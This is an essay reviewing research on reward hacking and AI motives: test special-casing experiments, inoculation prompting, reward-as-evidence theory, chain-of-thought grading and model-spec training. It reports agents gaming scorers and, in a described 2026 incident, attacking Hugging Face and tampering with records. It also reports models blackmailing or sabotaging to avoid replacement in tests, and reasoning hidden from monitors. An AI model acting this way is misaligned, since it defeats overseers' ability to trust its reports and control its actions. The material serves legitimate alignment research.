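If all three types are as successful as possible, they behave alike in training, and all exploit any flaw in the reward. They can behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might try to disable the systems people use to oversee it, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training. Mallen therefore thinks it is a mistake to record that a model exploits its rewards without asking what motivates it.

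If the reward never erred, special-casing and flattery would no longer score well, so training would remove kludges made of these aims. But a fitness-seeker would write good patches because nothing else would score well, and so would a schemer waiting for deployment. Improving the reward can therefore eliminate some bad motives while making others impossible to distinguish from good ones by their results.

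Such motives may still be unlikely. Mallen's model identifies patterns that training would preserve if they arose, but whether they arise depends partly on the AI system's earlier tendencies. He concedes that his model leaves out reflection, which he thinks might be the main source of an AI system's motives. He notes that culture, as well as natural selection, has greatly shaped people's motives.

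### Correct solutions, suspicious reasoning

So far the reward has had to judge only what the assistant does. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought, and training usually makes the reasoning more probable along with the answer. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, found that this can teach a model to game its tests even when every answer it learns from is honest. They proceeded as follows:

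1. They gave the model GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each came with several tests, one of them wrong. They instructed it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it did so in 28% of its answers.
2. They kept only honest solutions. They sampled ten answers to each problem, used another language model to identify special-casing, and then checked solutions by hand, removing two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
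3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, including the reasoning, but deleted the instruction to pass the tests at any cost.
4. They measured how often the trained model special-cased its answers to new problems of the same kind.

The trained model special-cased more often than it had before training. When the researchers repeated the training with the instruction left in place, the rate fell. They used supervised fine-tuning, without a reward signal, but choosing only honest solutions served the same purpose as a perfect pass-or-fail reward.

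Training on honest examples with the instruction to special-case deleted produced nearly as much special-casing as ordinary training on only special-cased answers. The comparison is less striking than it sounds because the ordinary training kept the instruction, so the model was learning to special-case when told to and was then tested without being told.

Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the same examples. Special-casing increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already special-cased often. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more special-casing than training with it. This makes it unlikely that the examples worked only through hidden patterns peculiar to GPT-4o-mini, though such patterns may have strengthened the effect there.

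The researchers think the model's reasoning causes this. In one example, the model considers building in a workaround for the incorrect tests, decides to write the correct logic first, and then submits an honest solution. An update that makes the whole text more probable also makes the model more likely to consider a workaround next time, when it may decide to use one.

Readers disputed how common such passages were. One asked for random examples, and the researchers replied that most of the reasoning was not very suspicious and did not mention passing tests. Of ten sampled texts, seven looked innocent, one was borderline and two were clearly suspicious. The researchers then had a language model assess the whole set. Half of the texts mentioned a test, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The researchers wrote that "only" half mentioned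 a test, while the reader thought that was a large proportion.

The most informative figure seems to be the 32% of examples that express an intention to pass the tests, since a programmer who has been shown some tests might innocently mention them. Given that share, it is not very surprising that the model learned the intention. The result is still notable because the answers were honest, but the examples were much less clean than their labels suggest. Training a model on the code alone would directly test the researchers' explanation. They agreed that this would be valuable, and without it the explanation is plausible but unproven.

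They also emphasised that the training and test problems came from the same source, so the model did not fail because it faced a new kind of task. A critic pointed out that they had filtered special-cased answers out of the training set but not the test set. This is true, but any reward that favours honest answers creates the same difference.

The experiment used one kind of coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and Azarbal and colleagues say their procedure is almost certainly not why today's leading models exploit rewards. The experiment still exposes an ambiguity in the idea of a reward that never errs. The labels were right about the code but did not assess the reasoning, and the training shaped both. The researchers conclude that it may be necessary to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes.

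### Changing the instructions instead of the reward

If deleting an instruction can make honest examples harmful, adding one might make them more useful. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a way to do this. The researchers generate answers while telling the model not to misbehave, then train it as though it had given those answers to a prompt that allowed misbehaviour. The model thus learns to behave well even when it has permission not to.

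The method reduced four kinds of misbehaviour without changing the scoring: writing answers to suit the evaluation at the expense of quality, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the program that evaluates the code, and sycophancy. It seems most useful when the scoring is faulty. In an early experiment with a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training did slightly better. The method can make models somewhat worse at following instructions, perhaps because it trains them on answers that do not follow the prompt.

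Inoculation prompting leaves bad training examples unchanged but adds an instruction that requests the bad behaviour. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on solutions that passed a visible test but failed on other inputs, and instructed it during training to write such solutions. When they removed the instruction after training, the model special-cased the test less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same solutions without the instruction.

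The policy-gradient formula suggests why this might work, since supervised fine-tuning follows the same gradient with the credit fixed at 1. If the instruction already makes special-casing probable, the gradient is small and the model learns little from the example. Without the instruction, special-casing is improbable, and the update has to create a general tendency towards it. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. In four settings, the instructions that produced the most unwanted behaviour before training also tended to prevent it best afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the instructions also helped prevent special-casing after training in one model that had special-cased no more when told to.

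In the restaurant reviews, telling the model during training to give higher ratings when a review mentioned ambience preserved most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost. The method worked less reliably for sycophancy. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. If such a small change in wording can alter what a model learns from identical answers, the answers alone do not determine its dispositions.

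A bad habit is more serious if it leads to others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on exploits that cause minor harm raised the rate of successful exploitation from 28% to 78% in tasks where it would cause serious harm. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the habit spread.

Late in 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model which learned to exploit its coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tasks was acceptable, most of this wider misbehaviour disappeared, even though the model went on exploiting the tasks and the rewarded behaviour was much the same.

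A proposal from Anthropic may help to explain this. It compares a language model to an author who can portray a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. Cheating without permission suggests that the assistant is the sort of character who cheats and might do other bad things, while cheating with permission suggests only that it does as it is told. Similarly, bluffing at poker does not show that someone is a liar. The comparison fits the results, but other explanations might too.

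Inoculation may also hide a disposition without removing it. Tan and others trained models on code with security flaws, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training reduced this effect in the usual tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained this way still misbehaved under various other instructions, some of them harmless. The models seem to have learned to misbehave in some contexts and not in others, which is not the same as having no motive to misbehave.

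### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what led them to do it. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

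The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. They were looking for a way to make it accept work they had not done as instructed. Some continued even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

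This behaviour is much closer to the tendency to pass the check than to the tendency to do the work. But it does not fit a simple picture in which each agent maximises its own score, because some ran experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the others. The incident took place during an evaluation, and the investigators did not establish which rewards in earlier training, if any, had given the agents this aim. The behaviour could therefore come from flawed rewards, from the way correct rewards generalised, or from both.

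The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also tampered on a small scale with parts of roughly 7% of the records the investigators assessed.

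As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents were guarding against, and the answers they already had would have passed. The agents therefore tried to deceive the scorer because of what they believed about it, not because of how it actually worked. Correcting a scoring rule changes what earns a high score, but a system whose goal is to pass will act on what it believes the rule to be, whether or not that belief is true.

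## Can a reward be treated as evidence about what is valuable?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think we should understand rewards as evidence about a goal, not as the goal itself. An agent whose goal is a high score has a motive to deceive its scorer. If it cared about the work instead, and took a high score only as a sign that the work was good, deceiving the scorer would just make the score less informative.

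### Two roles for reward

In standard theory, the reward signal has two roles. It corrects the agent's estimates, through the temporal-difference error, and it is the quantity whose total the agent tries to maximise. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that nothing plays both roles in people, because the first requires something simple and innate and the second requires something people try to achieve.

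One candidate for the reward is the signal that food, sex and bodily harm trigger from birth. This signal works well for learning what to value. If a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, for example, the signal can raise the value the mouse gives to the sound. But if such signals were also the goal of everything we do, science and love would be worth pursuing only as ways of getting more of them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. De Font-Reaulx points out that we treat behaviour like this, such as compulsive scrolling through bad news, as a disorder, and that we can resist it when we reflect.

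The other candidate is success in goals that people have acquired, such as proving a theorem. Haas describes a version of this view from Juechems and Summerfield, who note that animals, unlike video game players, receive no points from their environment. They suggest that people may generate rewards by measuring how far they are from goals they have set themselves, such as getting married. De Font-Reaulx objects that acquiring a new ultimate goal looks like learning, and that learning needs an aim, which ultimate goals were supposed to provide. He adds that proving a theorem and eating sugar play very different roles in the mind.

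The first of these objections may be answerable. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) examines how people could acquire rewards by association and from one another. Money, for example, might become rewarding in itself after being paired with food often enough. A person could then acquire a goal without aiming at anything. But this would not explain how someone could discover that a goal was a mistake.

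In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that wanting something for its own sake consists in the brain treating it as a reward, so that representing it drives learning. A father wants his daughter to flourish if the thought that she is flourishing drives learning in him this way. He wants her to flourish, not to receive the signal, so the theory avoids the problem of the button. But on this theory reward determines what he wants, whereas de Font-Reaulx thinks a reward can misrepresent what is worth wanting.

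### The comparison with perception

De Font-Reaulx's view, which he calls evidentialism, is that reward signals provide evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind represents and tries to obtain. He compares this with sight, where light from a tree produces a signal in the eye that leads us to represent the tree as ten metres away. That representation is about the tree's distance, not about the eye. In the same way, a reward signal from eating cake leads us to represent cake as valuable. An earlier essay, *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, makes the same suggestion, using the example of someone who tries escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, enjoys them and concludes that they are good.

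If this is right, we can discount a reward signal from a button once we know its source, as we can with an optical illusion. Other evidence can also change what we want. Someone who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories may want it less without tasting it again.

It's less clear what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a single quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx says that rational agents don't determine an option's value, just as they don't determine its weight. But the example of Kurt shows that an agent can represent value as independent of itself without there being anything to get right. An agent could therefore treat its rewards as fallible evidence and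 still have no good reason to pursue what it thinks they indicate.

Calling an agent's reward "evidence" does not change its behaviour either. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can still converge on the true values if the signal is right on average. But an agent that learns this way makes the same updates as one whose goal is the signal, and it would learn to press the button just as readily. To discount the reward from the button, it needs beliefs about what produced the signal. Computer scientists had already built models of agents with such beliefs.

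### A written reward as a clue

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, so her reward does not penalise it. If the robot takes her reward literally, it may drive into lava. However, a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour everywhere Alice tested the robot, so her choice of reward is no evidence that she thinks lava is harmless.

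The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. Let $r$ be a candidate for the true reward, and let $V_r(\tilde r)$ be how good, by the standard of $r$, the training behaviour would be if the designer wrote $\tilde r$. In simplified notation, the probability that she writes $\tilde r$ is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta V_r(\tilde r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\beta V_r(r')}}$$

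where the sum covers every reward she could have written, and $\beta$ now measures how good she is at designing rewards. The agent then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid \tilde r) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r)\,P(r)$$

Suppose the programming assistant considers three things users might want, and starts by thinking them equally likely. Its designer could have rewarded passing tests or short patches, and she chose tests. In training, a patch works exactly when it passes. Rewarding tests produces patches that work and pass 90% of the time and are short 50% of the time. Rewarding brevity would have made every patch short, but only 40% would have worked and passed. With $\beta = 5$, the formula gives:

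| What users may want | Value if she rewards tests | Value if she rewards brevity | Chance she rewards tests | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| working code | 0.9 | 0.4 | 92% | 33% | 48% |
| passing tests | 0.9 | 0.4 | 92% | 33% | 48% |
| short code | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8% | 33% | 4% |

Her choice makes it unlikely that users want short code above all. But it leaves the odds even between users wanting code that works and wanting code that passes the tests, because she would have been equally likely to reward passing tests in either case. Training on more tasks of this kind doesn't change those odds. Each successful patch both works and passes the tests, so both hypotheses predict its reward equally well.

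### When to ask

In the next example, there is no third hypothesis, and the assistant has a task with a faulty test. One patch works but fails the test, and another passes but does not work. If the patch users want is worth 1 and the other 0, either choice has an expected value of 0.5. If the assistant can get a reliable answer from a user, and asking subtracts 0.1, then asking first has an expected value of 0.9.

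More generally, if it assigns probability $p$ to users wanting working code, the expected value of its best guess is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. It should therefore ask whenever the penalty for asking is less than the smaller of the two. In the training tasks it has no reason to ask, because the same patch is right on both hypotheses. The two assistants with different tendencies had equally ambiguous training, but nothing in them represented the ambiguity, so they acted on whichever tendency was stronger.

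An agent that is uncertain about its reward and has nobody to ask will not necessarily be cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected value over several candidate rewards is the same as maximising their average. If lava is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, its average is 0, and the robot treats it like neutral ground. They therefore made their robot score each square by its lowest value across a sample of plausible rewards.

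"Inverse Reward Design" tested this approach on small grid maps, comparing a robot that treated its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted with one that took the reward literally. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5% of the test map. In the hardest version, the robots had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. The first robot still entered lava less often than the literal one. Both did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target, and the first robot did worse because the more complex relationship between the raw measurements and the reward made its inference harder. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and the researchers expected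 that it would be better to use the robot's uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Learning from somebody who is teaching

People can volunteer information as well as answer questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the number $\theta$ that determines it, and the robot has to infer $\theta$ from what she does. The robot tries to satisfy her desires without adopting them as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get her coffee but does not want any itself.

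In one of their examples, a person makes two items of office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49 and she considers only the value of her own two items, she will make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected her to act this way, and initially thought every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, would infer only that $\theta$ was below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But a robot that understands this as a sign that she hardly minds which she gets will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

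People seem to teach in this way without being told to. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a small experiment in which people prepared recipes with a robot. They succeeded more often when the robot was programmed to allow for teaching than when it was programmed to treat them as just acting efficiently. One participant said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible, whichever robot she was working with.

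### Evidence from a faulty channel

So far the person has known the true reward and behaved sensibly in light of it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask what happens if the signal may be wrong. They distinguish the true reward $\dot R(s)$ in a situation from the observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where $C_s$ describes how that situation distorts the signal. For example, a household robot may find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the highest possible reading.

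If the reward readings could be distorted in any way whatsoever, the robot can't learn from them what to do. Every hypothesis about the true rewards has a mirror image that replaces each reward with 1 minus its value and changes the distortions so that the readings stay the same. The better the robot does under one hypothesis, the worse it does under the other. It can't tell whether the shower reading is false and baking cakes is good, or the other way round.

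Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence of true ones can do almost as badly as possible, even if only a few situations have false readings and good situations are plentiful. The agent settles on the situation that looks best, which may be one of the few with a false reading. The theorem concerns the worst case, not how often it would happen, but it shows that treating reward as evidence does not guarantee safety.

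They trace part of the problem to the fact that an ordinary agent learns about a situation's reward only when it is in that situation. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and knows that at most one room distorts its observations. Only the shower may be good, both rooms may be good, or neither may be. Now suppose the robot receives reports about both rooms in each room, and all the reports agree that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. If either value were wrong, both rooms would have to be distorting the reports, which the robot knows is not the case. More generally, if at most $q$ places distort reports and more than $2q$ places report on the same situation, the majority must be right.

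This remedy works better for faulty sensors than for faulty judgements. If every reviewer of a patch relies on the same flawed tests, adding reviewers will increase agreement without making their verdict more accurate. Everitt and colleagues accept that mistaken human evaluations probably require different assumptions.

### What the evidence leaves open

De Font-Reaulx gives a sufficient condition for ordinary learning to converge on the true values, at least when the agent keeps a separate estimate for each situation. The signal $o$ has to equal basic value $u_\theta$ on average after every kind of step:

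$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,o \mid s,a,s'\,\right] = u_\theta(s,a,s')$$

Random errors are harmless under this condition. If an apple is worth 1 and its signal is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the estimates will average 1. But he notes that learning fails if, for example, the signal responds to sugar when what matters is healthy eating, because eating more cake only makes the agent more confident that cake is good.

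Misleading rewards can also stop an agent from asking users what they want. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds and assumes that, when the two patches differ, the reward goes to the patch users want 90% of the time, with independent errors. But the reward actually always goes to the patch that passes the test. After one reward for a broken patch that passed, the assistant puts the odds at 9 to 1 that users want passing tests. After two, it puts them at 81 to 1 and will ask only if the penalty for asking is less than about 0.012. It has treated two results of the same flaw as independent evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed the simplicity of their model of designers' errors as a limitation and planned to study systematic errors.

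Even perfectly accurate evidence may fit several candidates for the true reward. Sometimes this doesn't matter, as when one candidate is double another. But a reward of 0 for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every policy then does equally well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that earlier methods for inferring rewards from behaviour used a rule of thumb to choose among the many rewards consistent with it. The ambiguity is harmful when the evidence fits both a reward for working code and a reward for passing tests, and a question can distinguish the two only if the agent is considering both.

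The method needs a list of candidate rewards to start from. If neither of the assistant's hypotheses mentions users' unfinished drafts, a user may truthfully answer that she wants working code, and the assistant will become certain of its goal and delete her drafts. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the agent begins with a probability for each possible true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method cannot be expected to work unless one of the candidates is close to the truth. If their robot had described terrain only by its colour values, for example, probably no reward it could express would have captured what Alice wanted.

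An agent that asks what users need, and changes its plan when they answer, seems closer to acting for their reasons than one that repeats whatever earned reward. But in these models, the rewards teach the agent only what people want. The aim of providing it is a fixed objective that the researchers wrote into the algorithm. Nobody knows how to write such an objective directly into a large neural network. If engineers tried to instil it with rewards, they would again have to make sure that training had not produced some other motive that led to the same behaviour.

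No major AI company appears to have described training a large language model this way. Calculating the update is already difficult in small environments, because the agent has to work out how it would have behaved under each reward the designer might have written. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the agent asks people about situations where it is uncertain, and today's chatbots can ask clarifying questions too. But a chatbot may ask them only because training rewarded asking, without keeping track of several hypotheses about its goal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes closest in its first stage, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula to treat raters' choices as evidence about a hidden score. In the second stage, engineers usually train the language model to maximise the best-fitting scores, so any uncertainty about what the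 raters wanted no longer affects what it learns.

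## Does it help to train on reasons as well as outcomes?

When engineers train a language model on scores, the model can learn what the raters knew about why one answer was better only through those scores. A pass-or-fail reward can convey the least of this information.

### At most one bit

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a patch passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

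$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 when $p$ is 0.5. It is about 0.83 if the programming assistant passes 26% of the time, and about 0.08 if it passes 1% of the time. The assistant may read fifty files and write thousands of words before it stops, but the reward for all of this still carries at most one bit.

Over thousands of attempts, a model can learn a great deal from rewards for passing tests. But if the patches that work are always the ones that pass, no number of results can show whether the designer wanted patches that work or patches that pass. More detailed feedback solves this problem only if it helps distinguish between these two goals.

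Designers can try to give a model feedback on its reasons by scoring the reasoning that led to an answer. They can also write the reasons down and train the model on that text.

### Scoring the reasoning

When an attempt succeeds, a pass-or-fail reward credits a careful diagnosis and a pointless detour equally. A process reward scores each step separately, so training can discourage the detour while encouraging the rest. It also provides more information about failures. If a twelve-step attempt fails and each step is equally likely to be the first wrong one, identifying that step adds 3.6 bits of information.

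In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the individual steps of mathematical solutions. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick one solution from many candidates. It picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried step rewards for reinforcement learning while developing its R1 model but gave them up, partly because it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, and partly because the learned grader led to reward hacking.

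A rubric is a written list of what a good answer should do. For a patch, the list might include finding the cause of the fault and checking that users' drafts would survive. A language model judges whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of those judgements. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as rewards for medical questions. The model trained with their best version scored roughly 30% higher, in relative terms, on a medical benchmark than one trained with a grader that gave each answer one overall rating. But the sum still discards information. Ten yes-or-no judgements can carry 10 bits, while a total from 0 to 10 can carry at most about 3.5.

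Textual feedback can keep the reasons that a scalar reward leaves out. A critic might write that a patch deletes drafts because it clears the whole user record, and the system can then revise the patch or the instructions that led to it. In GEPA, a method that Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025, a language model reads the records of earlier attempts, writes down what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. On average across their tasks, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. However, it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the improvement lasts only while the prompt is in use.

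### An explanation is one more output

When a grader scores explanations, training favours those that score well. Suppose a rubric gives a point for explaining how a patch will help users. One assistant works out what the users need and writes its patch accordingly. Another finds a patch that passes and then adds the same explanation. Both earn the point, and the update makes the explanation more probable in both. The second assistant resembles the person in Schlosser's account who offers a consideration because others find it acceptable. Training may even reinforce the second assistant's method faster, since writing a plausible explanation is usually easier than finding out what users need.

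A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and the answer depends partly on it. The experiment with honest solutions and suspicious reasoning suggested that what a model writes there can also affect what it later does. Scoring the chain of thought still carries a risk, because a grader that penalises suspicious reasoning can teach a model to leave it out of the text and carry on as before. People who monitor the model would then lose a warning sign.

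For this reason, OpenAI tries to keep chains of thought from its graders. In the original version of deliberative alignment, a 2024 training method, the reinforcement learning grader received the company's rules and the model's answer but not the chain of thought. This separation is easy to break by accident, and OpenAI has disclosed that graders received chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning harder to monitor, and it still aims to avoid it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

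A drawback of this policy is that a reward that never depends on the reasoning can't directly favour good reasons over bad ones that lead to the same answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the reasoning can still be used during training to test how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from it. This may reveal a model's bad motives without giving it good ones.

### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

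A model can also learn about reasons from text that nobody grades. Language models first learn to predict a vast amount of text, and later learn from example conversations how to behave as an assistant. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between the two. They generate varied documents that discuss a model spec, which describes how a model should behave and why. They train the model to predict these documents, and then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour.

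Their simplest experiment uses preferences about cheese. They wrote two specs that gave the model the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained these preferences by the value of affordable things, the other by a fondness for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one of the specs, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

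The two copies also differed on topics other than cheese. The first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds.

The examples fitted both values equally well, as with the assistant that had two tendencies, so the documents determined which value each copy learned. They provided information that no reward for those answers could have provided.

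The method worked for both values, so its success is not evidence that the reasons in a spec are good, and someone still has to choose those reasons.

### An agent about to be replaced

Li and colleagues then studied a more serious kind of behaviour, "agentic misalignment". In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company information or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why it is risky to reason that the end justifies the means. It also used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

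The researchers compared their method with the supervised part of deliberative alignment, in which engineers show a model the rules while it writes out its reasoning and answers, then remove the rules and fine-tune it on the results. The model learns to recall the rules and reason about them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that full deliberative alignment cut covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3. It adds that the models may have behaved better partly because they were better at noticing tests.

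In Li and colleagues' experiment, both approaches used examples that were ordinary conversations of one question and one answer, with nothing like the email agent's situation. The average rates of harmful behaviour were as follows:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

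Models trained on the documents and on examples without written reasoning did better than models trained only on examples with reasoning. So the benefit did not depend on training the chain of thought directly.

More examples can close the gap, however. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Adding the documents always helped compared with the same examples alone. But for Qwen3-32B, enough examples with reasoning brought harmful behaviour close to zero without any documents. At that point the test could no longer distinguish the two methods, though a harder test might. For now, the safer conclusion is that the documents let a model learn from far fewer examples, not that they teach it something examples cannot.

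The order of training may matter too. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a co-author said the agentic tests used models already trained as assistants because the team wanted to know whether the method would improve finished models. A reader worried that a model that already has an idea of itself might take the documents as a description of what its trainers want to see, and play along. Even if the documents gave good reasons, such a model could learn to state them all without acting on any of them.

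### Rules with and without explanations

If understanding the reasons helps, a spec that explains its rules should work better than one that only states them. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule. The third was about as long as the second but added more detailed subrules instead of explanations. They used the same amount of training text for each spec.

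Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. So a designer who wants a model to behave well in new situations can get some of the benefit of explanations just by making the rules more specific.

Explanations had a clearer advantage against what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. With the rules alone, this occurred in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B and 6% for Qwen3-32B. Subrules reduced the figures to 12% and 2%, and explanations to 2% and 0%. This is what one would expect if the explanations affected how the models applied the rules. A rule against letting outsiders interfere with the company's systems might seem to permit an agent to sabotage its replacement, but not when it comes with the explanation that it exists to keep people in control.

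### Good behaviour with better explanations

Anthropic tested a related idea on its own models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published three days after *Model Spec Midtraining*. When tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 the opportunity to engage in blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, it did so an average of 22% of the time.

They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 records of an AI system declining temptations very similar to those in the tests, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they instead selected training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, the results were worse. They think this model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of what to do in such situations.

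The researchers then changed the explanations while keeping the good behaviour. They added an instruction before generating each answer, such as to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training and again kept only answers in which the AI system resisted the temptation. These answers discussed ethical obligations more actively than the earlier ones, which had often just ignored the opportunity to do harm. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3%. Repeating some comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set gave similar results, so the difference was not due to the amount of data.

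Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that a user sees. They had switched off the model's extended thinking for all these datasets. They therefore compared good actions with better and worse public explanations, which does not show that they trained the model's private reasons.

The better answers probably also differed in other ways, such as tone and care. Deleting an instruction between generating an answer and training on it is also close to recontextualisation, which can reduce misbehaviour by itself. It would be useful to compare these results with training on equally careful answers that gave no ethical reasons. Without that comparison, the fall from 15% to 3% shows only that something in the text besides the chosen action matters a great deal, though ethical explanation is the most plausible cause.

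### Advice to somebody else

A second dataset makes it harder to believe that the model only learned a habit of declining blackmail. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting round some form of oversight, and the model only gives advice. It never has to resist a temptation of its own or use any tools, and nobody offers it a chance to blackmail anyone, so the examples could hardly have taught it that habit. Yet 3 million tokens of these conversations achieved the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of the imitation tests, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

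Textual feedback was essential to this dataset. In the last step of making it, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When the researchers left this step out, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%, compared with 2% when they left out an earlier step that improved the users' questions. They could have used a reward to rank the first drafts, but not to produce the better answers.

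Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Unlike a record of actions, a story can include a character's reasons for acting. In one experiment, training on both the documents and the stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. Still, the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

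Li and Wichers were on a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and Kutasov worked on both studies. These connections make tests by other groups more valuable, though they don't count against the results.

### Tests by other groups

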